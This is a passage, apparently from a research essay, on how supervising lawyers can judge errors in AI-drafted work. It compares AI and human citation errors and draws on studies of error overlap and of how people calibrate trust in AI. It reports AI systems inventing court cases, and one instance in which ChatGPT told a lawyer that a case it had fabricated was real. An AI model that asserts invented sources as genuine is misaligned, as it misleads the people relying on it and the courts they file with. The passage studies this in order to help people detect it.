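The *rate* is the share of items, such as citations, that a delegate gets wrong. The *location* of errors is the set of tasks or topics where they occur. *Severity* is the harm an error does if nobody catches it. *Visibility* is the chance that a reader notices something wrong without opening a source. *Dependence* means that one error makes another more likely, in the same document or in someone else's work on the same question.

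An error rate alone can mislead a supervisor. Suppose an associate and an AI system each draft ten briefs, with 40 citations per brief, and each gets 20 of the 400 citations wrong. All the associate's errors are in two briefs on tax, a subject new to her, and she said so when she handed them in. The AI system makes two errors in every brief and gives no warning. A partner who checks only the citations in the two tax briefs catches all 20 of the associate's errors but only four of the AI system's. The missed errors matter even more if the system's errors are invented cases and the associate's are wrong page numbers.

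Each property can also differ between errors of commission (mistakes in what was written) and errors of omission (things left out). Omissions are harder to count because someone must first establish what a complete answer would contain. Most available studies count only errors of commission.

### Measuring whether two delegates fail on the same items

If AI systems failed on the same items as associates, a partner could rely on their sense of where associates go wrong when reviewing AI drafts. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted Cohen's kappa to measure this kind of overlap, which they called error consistency.

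Both delegates answer the same questions, and someone marks each answer right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate delegates will agree often by luck, so the formula subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Error consistency is then:

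κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the associate and the AI system handle the same 100 citations and each get 90 right. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The table gives four ways their errors could overlap.

| Both wrong | Only the associate wrong | Only the AI system wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
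| 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 86 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Both delegates have a 10% error rate in every row. A partner who rechecked only the ten citations that the associate got wrong would find six of the AI system's ten errors when κ is 0.56, and one when κ is zero. κ does not measure how bad the errors are or whether the two wrong answers resemble each other.

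Most of the measurements come from image recognition, which is very different from legal work. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks the same altered pictures, and in two of three experiments the overlap between human and machine errors was close to chance. The networks agreed with each other more than the people did. Newer vision models' errors overlap somewhat more with people's, with values between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). But people's errors also vary from person to person, and in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) the overlap between pairs of human observers averaged 0.489, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812. Two associates may therefore have quite different weak spots, and a partner's idea of "what juniors get wrong" is an average across juniors.

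### The case for a sharp difference

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Their mistakes cluster, so one calculus error usually comes with others, and they become more frequent when people are tired or distracted. Someone who is bad at calculus will also often answer "I don't know" to a calculus question. Schneier and Sanders write that AI errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster by topic, and that a language model is as confident when wrong as when right.

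If both claims are correct, the partner can no longer use a section's difficulty or the delegate's expressions of doubt to decide what to check.

Schneier and Sanders qualified their argument by noting that some AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer to a prompt a lot, and they do the same to people's answers to survey questions. Some models also handle the middle of a long document worse than its beginning and end, as people seem to. The essay supports its two main claims with examples but no measurements, and it describes models from before 2025, so both claims need testing.

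### How often AI systems invent law

Early measurements found very high error rates on legal questions. Dahl and colleagues (2024) put more than 200,000 questions about American court cases to each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. General-purpose models gave false answers at least 58% of the time. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that look up real documents before answering, and these still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) quotes both results. Magesh and colleagues' preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), used over 200 legal queries fixed in advance and found that Westlaw's AI research tool was accurate 42% of the time.

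Both studies asked models questions, while *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had them draft whole documents, which is closer to the work that got lawyers sanctioned. The researchers collected real filings containing AI fabrications, inferred prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions.

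GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. In briefs with forty citations each, these rates would mean about ten fabrications per brief for the GPT-3.5 models, one for every two briefs for GPT-4o, and two or three per brief for GPT-5.1. All three rates understate the total error rate, because citing a real case for a point it does not support did not count as a fabrication.

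The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 later citations, which makes it a landmark that a partner might recognize. For one GPT-4o model, the median was 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but fewer readers will know offhand whether it exists.

Results on models from late 2026 suggest that Liu and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that better models will not solve the problem, at least for outright invention by the strongest ones. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from decided Thai cases and checked whether each section of law they cited from memory exists. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995, and Claude Fable 5.1 none of 6,157. At the other extreme, Nemotron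 3 Nano Omni, a small model whose weights anyone can download, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

These rates do not carry over directly to American briefs. The researchers' database of Thai law has about 106,000 sections, which are easier to memorize than the millions of opinions American courts have issued. The researchers also left out citations they could not verify or rule out using the database. Still, in the same month and on the same questions, the rate ranged from zero to more than half depending on the model. A single error rate for AI is therefore not useful to supervisors. They need to know which system produced a draft, and they often don't have that information.

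### Five ways to get a citation wrong

Liu and colleagues also sorted citation errors into five types, based on what courts had found in real filings. The examples below come from filings they describe, except the page reference, which they altered to build a test.

| Error type | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which is not a real case | Look up the citation |
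| Case name mismatch | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look it up and compare the names |
| Incorrect pincite (the page within the decision) | Page 511 cited for a passage on page 514 | Turn to the page |
| Verbatim misquote | A sentence in quotation marks that does not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the text of the decision |
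| Content misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited on a point of defamation law that it does not discuss | Read the decision |

The top two rows cover fabricated citations. Misrepresentation, in the last row, may do more damage. In its summary of the Magesh study, Stanford HAI suggests that citing a real source that does not support the answer may be more pernicious than inventing a case. A tool that does this can still be free of hallucinations in the narrow sense that all its citations exist.

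All five types are errors of commission, as one would expect of a list drawn from court rulings.

### What people got wrong before AI

A high error rate for AI means little without a human rate to compare it with. The best human figures come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 cited claims by medical authors. The cited source did not properly support 16.9% of the claims, and 8.0% of the claims seriously misrepresented it. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, an author made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited papers that never mentioned the syndrome.

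The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that time. Rates varied widely between studies, and many studies counted citing a review article instead of the original research as an error, which a lawyer might find harsh. Even so, specialists writing for journals misrepresented their sources in roughly one citation in twelve, which is the human equivalent of Liu's content misrepresentation.

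Humans and AI differ in how often they invent sources. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that studies from before generative AI found some references to nonexistent sources, mostly due to carelessness. The audit by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, is more informative about the scale of the problem. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Until late 2022, the share they could not find was roughly stable, and the unfound references they inspected were mostly formatting problems or works missing from the databases. The share then rose sharply.

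By August 2025, missing references in excess of the old baseline made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed, and 1.91% on SSRN, which carries social science and law papers. The timing and the pattern across arXiv's subfields both fit AI as the cause, since subfields with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more missing references. These references got past human authors, so the rate in raw AI output would have been higher.

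There is little data on how often lawyers make errors in legal writing without AI. While testing software that checks citations, Liu and colleagues noticed 17 errors in federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021. Lawyers had written *Fuentes v. Shervin* for *Fuentes v. Shevin*, put volume 216 for volume 276, and changed a few words in quotations. The researchers found these errors only because the software had flagged passages they had assumed to be correct, so the 17 errors do not give a rate. No one checked how often the lawyers had misstated a holding. Invented cases occurred before AI, and the paper cites a 2009 ruling that discusses one, but they seem to have been rare.

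Most of the human slips can be traced to a real case. A reader who looks up *Fuentes v. Shervin* will soon find *Fuentes v. Shevin*, the case the lawyer miscopied. A fabricated citation often cannot be corrected this way, because no particular case was intended.

### Where the errors fall

AI errors do have patterns by topic, contrary to what Schneier and Sanders suggested, and a careful supervisor could use them. The models Dahl tested did worse on complex legal tasks, such as deciding whether two precedents conflict, than on simple ones, such as naming the author of an opinion. In the Thai benchmark, narcotics was one of the three weakest fields. Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain that in 69 of the 74 narcotics cases the court had applied law that has since been repealed, so a model that relied on current law would go wrong.

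Some patterns would be hard for a supervisor to guess, however. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that language models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about equally well either way. Nothing in such a question would seem difficult to a human reader, so these errors can look random to someone who doesn't know the pattern.

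The strongest evidence that AI errors resemble human ones comes from LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. After filtering out execution mistakes, they had 6,261 distinct wrong answers from people and 4,166 from two AI models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

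For each wrong answer, the researchers started from a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model then proposed small edits, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer as the person or AI. Each program they kept is a guess at the mistaken rule behind the answer. They found a matching program for about half of the human errors and 52% to 63% of the AI errors, depending on the model and setting.

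Both people's and the models' mistaken rules tended to be simpler than the correct rule, and some fit only part of the evidence. In one puzzle, the solver had to color the least common shape red. People's most frequent wrong answer matched a rule that colored the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. Among errors the method could explain, picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common kind for both people (45%) and the models (43% to 64%).

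The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from AI errors on the same puzzle. For the two AI configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A supervisor shown a wrong answer from either configuration would probably find the mistake familiar.

People and models made largely the same kinds of error, but tended to make them on different puzzles. The rank correlation between human and AI success rates, which would be 1 if the puzzles had the same order of difficulty for both, was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between the four AI configurations it was 0.49 to 0.82, although the highest values are probably due in part to three of the four being the same model at different settings. These findings are limited to two open-weight models and abstract puzzles, and about half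 the human errors remain unexplained.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found more overlap in which problems people and models get wrong. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both groups often chose "warmer", although the soup was not on the stove. Across the categories of problem, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of gemma-4-12b, the model that matched people best.

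That model was right only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, reached 90% and 87% but matched the human pattern less well. Two models are not much evidence for a trend, but if this holds more widely, a supervisor's intuitions will suit weak models better than strong ones, because strong models make fewer of the errors that people also make.

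Other comparisons also find partial overlap. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of text task and language. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that people found easy, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human judgments were wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of short-answer grading, reports that items on which human graders disagreed were not reliably harder for models.

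Knowing what people find hard therefore helps a supervisor predict where an AI system will fail, but not enough to choose six citations out of forty with much confidence. None of these studies used legal drafting, where the overlap between human and AI errors could be larger or smaller.

### Whether the errors show

The claim that AI errors come without signs of doubt is harder to test, because these studies mostly recorded whether an answer was right, not how sure it sounded. The claim is plausible for citations. *GhostCite* explains that a language model can fill a citation's fixed format with likely names and venues as easily for an invented source as for a real one. The format also has no obvious place to express doubt.

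Fabricated references get past readers. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references, and 85.3% of the fabrications they had identified were still there. Authors, reviewers and editors had had a chance to remove them, although journals rarely check every reference. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small qualitative study, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues watched people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks got denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

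Some AI tools do decline to answer, and the lawyer then at least knows which question still needs work. In the Magesh study, Ask Practical Law AI, a product from the owner of Westlaw, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. That category combines refusals with answers that lacked proper support, so it is unclear how often the tool declined.

The claim about people is weaker than it seems. People may say "I don't know" when asked directly, but the misrepresented sources that Baethge and Jergas counted were in published articles, where a citation seldom comes with a warning that the author is unsure. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave another group of people the same problems twice, participants tended to repeat their errors and would even justify them. An associate may well mention a doubt in conversation, which is valuable, but the finished brief usually looks confident whoever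 wrote it.

A partner who receives only the document therefore has little to judge it by, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. With an AI system, the partner mainly loses the conversation with the writer, because asking the system is not a dependable substitute. In *Mata*, ChatGPT told the lawyer that a case it had invented was real. None of this work shows how much less often AI systems voice justified doubt than people do.

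### What the work leaves out

There is less data on omissions than on any other part of the comparison, but for the strongest models they may be the most important part. In the Thai benchmark, when the 13 proprietary models could use a search tool to look up the law in force, they invented almost no sections. They cited more sections than the courts had, yet still missed between 12% and 31% of the sections the courts relied on. A reviewer who checked only that each cited section exists would have found almost nothing wrong.

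A list that differs from a court's can still be defensible, and some missing sections may not have mattered. No human lawyer took the test, so it does not show that AI systems omit more than people do. Baethge and Jergas could not supply a figure for human omissions in medical writing, because none of their 46 studies had counted citations that were wrongly left out.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study from a Dutch academic hospital, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which of each pair a doctor had written. The two versions scored about the same for correctness. The AI versions scored lower for completeness (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5 for the doctors' versions) and higher for conciseness.

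The difference between the AI system and the doctors was in what they left out, and it was modest. Reviewers noticed some of the problems, since both reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI ones. However, the reviewers were clinicians evaluating summaries for a study, and they probably read more closely than a busy colleague would. Omissions are also easier to find in a summary of a patient's file than in legal research, because the reviewer can read the whole file.

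### Which differences are well supported

Of the five properties, location shows the best-supported difference between AI and human errors. Studies of pictures, puzzles and quizzes all found that people and AI systems fail on partly different items, and even the studies that found the most similar reasoning found differences in where the errors fell. The difference is one of degree, and AI errors are not scattered at random.

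The evidence does not support any general difference in error rate between AI and people. Some AI models invent far more than any lawyer, while others almost never invent a statute, and human authors misrepresent real sources more often than many readers would expect. A supervisor can say that fabrication is much more typical of AI than of people, but not that AI makes more errors overall.

Little evidence compares the severity of AI and human errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that errors by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. But the study did not include human-written summaries for comparison, and both models are now old. In court, severity also depends on who suffers the harm. The invented cases in the city's filing in *Withers* may have done little damage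 to its argument, since the law they were cited for was correct, but the lawyer who cited them still faced consequences.

Some evidence suggests that AI errors are harder to spot than human errors, but it is incomplete. Fabricated citations look real, but human misreadings can also pass for accurate ones. A fair test would have to compare how people and AI systems express doubt about the same work.

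AI models share errors with each other more than with people, both in the puzzle study and in the older image experiments. This matters when one AI system checks another, because the checker may make the same errors. The evidence that errors cluster within a single document is mixed. Sanctioned filings, like the one in *Wadsworth*, often contain many fabrications, but a filing with many fabrications is also more likely to be caught.

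Zhao and colleagues found untraceable references spread more thinly in scientific papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few untraceable references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1. If legal filings follow the same pattern, a brief with fabricated citations typically has one or two among many sound ones, and a partner who checks the first six of forty citations and finds them real has learned little about the rest.

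## What past work tells a supervisor about future work

A partner who has seen an associate do good work will trust the associate's next brief more, as Morgan trusted Ayala in *Wadsworth*. The partner is judging unchecked work by work that someone has checked, which is reliable only if something stays the same between the two. With a person, that is roughly their skill and care, but it is less obvious what stays the same with an AI system.

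### Ten correct citations

Suppose a new associate is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of citations right, or careless, with 60% right. The partner checks ten citations from the associate's first assignments and finds all ten correct. A careful associate would manage that about 60% of the time, and a careless one about 0.6% of the time. The evidence therefore favors "careful" by a factor of:

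(0.95 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99

The partner's odds move from 1:1 to about 99:1, and the chance that the next citation is wrong drops from 22.5% to just over 5%. If an eleventh citation turned out wrong, the odds would fall by a factor of eight (0.40 / 0.05), to about 12:1.

Now suppose the delegate is an AI system, and the partner already knows that it gets 5% of citations wrong, each independently of the others. If the partner checks ten citations and finds them all correct, the chance that the next one is wrong is still 5%. A partner used to supervising people could easily take the ten correct citations as a sign of care and relax.

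Real AI systems lie between these cases. Nobody knows a system's error rate on a particular kind of work that precisely, and the rate varies between models and fields of law. The partner can therefore learn something about the system from ten correct citations, at least on the subject they came from.

The ten citations are evidence about another subject only to the extent that reliability in the two subjects is correlated. Suppose all ten were on contract law and the next brief is on tax. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the system is exactly as reliable on tax as on contracts, and a 50% chance that the two are unrelated, in which case the partner is back at even odds. The odds that the system is reliable on tax are then about 3:1, which is still useful but far below the 99:1 for contracts.

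### One skill and a scale of difficulty

Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, puts the usual assumption about people into a formula. Each person has a level of skill, each task has a level of difficulty, and only the gap between them matters:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Many versions also multiply the gap between skill and difficulty by a number specific to each task, because some tasks separate strong from weak candidates more sharply. For example, a strong associate might have a skill of 2 and a weak one a skill of 0, while a routine task has a difficulty of −1 and a hard one a difficulty of 2. These values are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

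| Result the partner sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task right | 95% | 73% | Strong, 1.3 to 1 |
| Routine task wrong | 5% | 27% | Weak, 5.7 to 1 |
| Hard task right | 50% | 12% | Strong, 4.2 to 1 |
| Hard task wrong | 50% | 88% | Weak, 1.8 to 1 |

A supervisor learns most about a person's ability from failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. Most supervisors know this intuitively. A law firm partner who finds a misspelled case name on page one will start to worry about the legal analysis on page twenty. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging people the "Ability Model".

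The model can fail for an AI system because tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for the system. When they aren't, the table overstates how strongly a mistake on a routine task indicates low skill and how strongly an excellent answer to a hard question indicates high skill.

Predicting future work from past work can also fail because there is no single skill to estimate. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model can do more, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If the work is evenly divided among them, a third of the answers will be wrong. The same user would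 give the first model only arithmetic and get no errors.

### Whether AI systems have a general skill

A single factor explains much of the difference between AI models' benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits scores with one capability number per model and one difficulty number per benchmark. The paper acknowledges that capability is not really a single number, but its results still agreed with expert assessments.

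This helps a firm choose between two products, because the model that does better on most tests will probably do better on the firm's work too. It is much less help to a partner who has one product and wants to know which of its answers to check. Part of the 90% comes from comparing old models, which were bad at everything, with new ones, which are good at most things. Krakauer points this out, and also found that on a set of four benchmarks the share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The 64% is based on only four models, so it is a hint at most. Benchmark scores are also averages over many questions, so two models with the same average can fail on different ones.

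A single skill explains less of the difference between models on safety tests than on tests of ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids common falsehoods. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. A lawyer who sees a chatbot decline a dubious request therefore can't infer that it is conscientious in general or that its citations are real.

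### What people infer from a few results

People tend to apply the one-skill model to AI anyway. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI system. They expected an AI teammate's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a human's. Those who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

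Vafa and colleagues ran the first large study of how people generalize from one AI answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so they treated only some answers as evidence about other questions. Wrong answers changed their estimates more often than right ones. A model trained on the survey responses predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

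Vafa and colleagues then used the same predictions to compare eight language models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best for a user willing to rely on an answer at 50% confidence, but worst for a user who required 99% confidence, as someone filing papers in court might. The differences at 99% were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from zero to one), and all eight models are now old. But the same problem could occur with newer models, because people see more good answers from a more capable model, and some of the generalizations they make from those answers will be wrong.

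Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect AI to find the same problems hard that people do. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school math test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%, but ChatGPT's results had no relation to how hard people found a problem. It missed roughly a fifth of both the easy and the hard problems.

Another 222 participants then predicted which problems a randomly chosen person would get right, and 911 predicted which ones ChatGPT would. Predicted accuracy fell as problems got harder for people, about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. ChatGPT's actual accuracy did not vary with how hard people found the problems. Participants who saw ChatGPT fail a problem also lowered their estimates more if people find that problem easy, as the one-skill model implies.

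In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants each make 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI system. After each choice, participants saw whether their pick had succeeded. The person was right 78% of the time on problems that people find easy and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI system was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to use AI only for the hard problems. By the end, 34% of those who had worked with a human-like system, which had a name and appeared to type its answers, chose AI for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of those who had worked with a system presented as a "black box".

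That is a bad result for human-like interfaces but a fairly encouraging one for learning from feedback. In the experiment, 55% of participants with the human-like system and 73% of those with the black box found the best policy, so most people in both groups worked out a pattern that contradicted their expectations. But they had advantages that a supervising lawyer lacks. The experiment labeled the two kinds of problem by color, the system never changed, and every participant learned immediately whether each answer was right.

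The researchers also ran a field test with a parenting chatbot, which suggests that people react to how strange an error looks as well as how much harm it does. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real chatbot answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were understandable misreadings, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one (an example adapted from the researchers' own). Others were bizarre, such as answering the same question with advice about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable errors wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact good, so parents put off by the bizarre errors may have trusted it too little. For a supervisor, trusting a tool too much may be the more serious mistake. A tired associate might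 also misstate a holding, so when an AI tool does it, the supervisor may not lose as much trust in the tool as they should.

How much projection misleads a supervisor depends on the system. ChatGPT 3.5 was an extreme case because its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found the tasks. On puzzles and text tasks, more recent models tended to do better where people did better, so a supervisor who assumes that hard tasks are riskier will be right more often than not. But it would be a mistake to be as sure of this as with an associate.

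People also project their own preferences onto AI systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. Their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and each person's predictions leaned toward their own choices. Participants with more experience of AI did no better. A partner may likewise assume that an AI system would weigh a bold argument against a safe one the way the partner would.

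### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

Law firms increasingly use a single AI product for research, drafting and summarizing, so an impression formed on one task can carry over to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much it does. In the study, 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, in varying order, with ten trials of each. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

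Participants carried their impressions of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with one about three points higher, or four in a simpler version of the analysis. Once the researchers accounted for the participant's impression, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. People also handed the assistant more of the work when they thought it was more accurate.

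Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and results from real models suggest that a model good at one task is more likely to be good at another. The 3:1 calculation above also supports some carry-over. It misled people in this experiment because the researchers had set the three accuracies separately, but a supervisor rarely knows whether an AI's accuracy on one task is related to its accuracy on another.

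Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities, also behind the 99:1 figure) prescribes. A reanalysis by the same researchers, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), complicates the conclusion that people learn about AI too cautiously. It found that 67.3% of the reported changes were exactly zero, while the reports that did move averaged about 95% of the change the formula prescribes. The second figure covers only cases where someone reacted, so it does not show that people are good learners underneath, and an unchanged number on a slider may hide a small change of mind. Still, a supervisor whose opinion of a tool stays the same through several surprises and then shifts sharply needs different help from one who always adjusts a little too slowly. A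 written tally of results would probably help the first supervisor more.

### Unexpected errors and unclear ones

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks put people off AI more than errors on hard ones, as we would expect if people judged AI by the one-skill model. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from very simple to fairly complex. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

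Bids fell as the number of errors rose, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect of difficulty. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about five cents, and even two extra errors moved bids by only two or three cents. Easy errors did lower people's general expectations of AI in a questionnaire. They also lowered bids among participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool made five errors. So the experiment does not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, who mostly measured beliefs, but it suggests that people's beliefs can change without changing what they do.

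Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of a tool's pattern of success and failure. The pattern is aligned if it matches what the user expected, and clear if the user is confident about where the tool works. An aligned pattern is quicker to learn, but a surprising one can become just as clear if it is simple or the user has enough experience. Calculators, for example, are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people have little trouble relying on them. Both patterns in the experiment were clear because the errors all fell at one end of a visible scale. The researchers suggest testing patterns that are harder to notice, which they expect to reduce reliance more.

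Some weaknesses of legal AI are surprising but clear once explained. In the Thai narcotics cases, for example, a partner who knows that the law has changed can check the date of every statute. Other AI weaknesses, such as the trouble with Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry, stay unclear even to an attentive supervisor. These unclear weaknesses are the main obstacle to learning from a track record.

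### A record by task and by model version

A tool's average accuracy can mislead even when it is correct. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the things it knows. The planks sag between pylons, and longer spans are more dangerous. If half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). In the model, doubling the number of pylons halves every span and so reduces failures, but the spans remain just as uneven, and the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

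The calculation assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. A lawyer who uses a tool for the same routine contract summary every week may work almost entirely within a small part of that range, so past summaries are good evidence of how the tool will do on the next one. Gans also shows that a tool too risky to use blindly can be worth having once the user knows where it is reliable. But learning this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once, or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

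Learning how reliable a tool is at each kind of work is slow. Suppose a firm has checked 300 citations from one tool and found no errors. A tool with a 1% error rate would produce a run that long only about 5% of the time, so the firm can be fairly confident that the overall rate is lower. But if the citations are spread evenly over ten fields of law and three versions of the model, each combination has only ten. A tool that got a quarter of its citations wrong would get through ten without an error about 6% of the time. The firm can pool the results, which assumes that they all reflect the same skill, or treat each combination separately and know very little about it. A sensible compromise is to give some weight to results from neighboring fields and check more closely where direct results are few.

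An update to the model also weakens the record, and the firm may not hear about it. By Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's figures, a lawyer who used free ChatGPT from mid-2024 until GPT-5.1 arrived could have ended up with more than five times as many fabricated citations without changing anything. As with a change of subject, an even chance that the new version's reliability is unrelated to the old one's reduces odds of 99:1 to about 3:1. An update can also improve a tool, making the old record too pessimistic.

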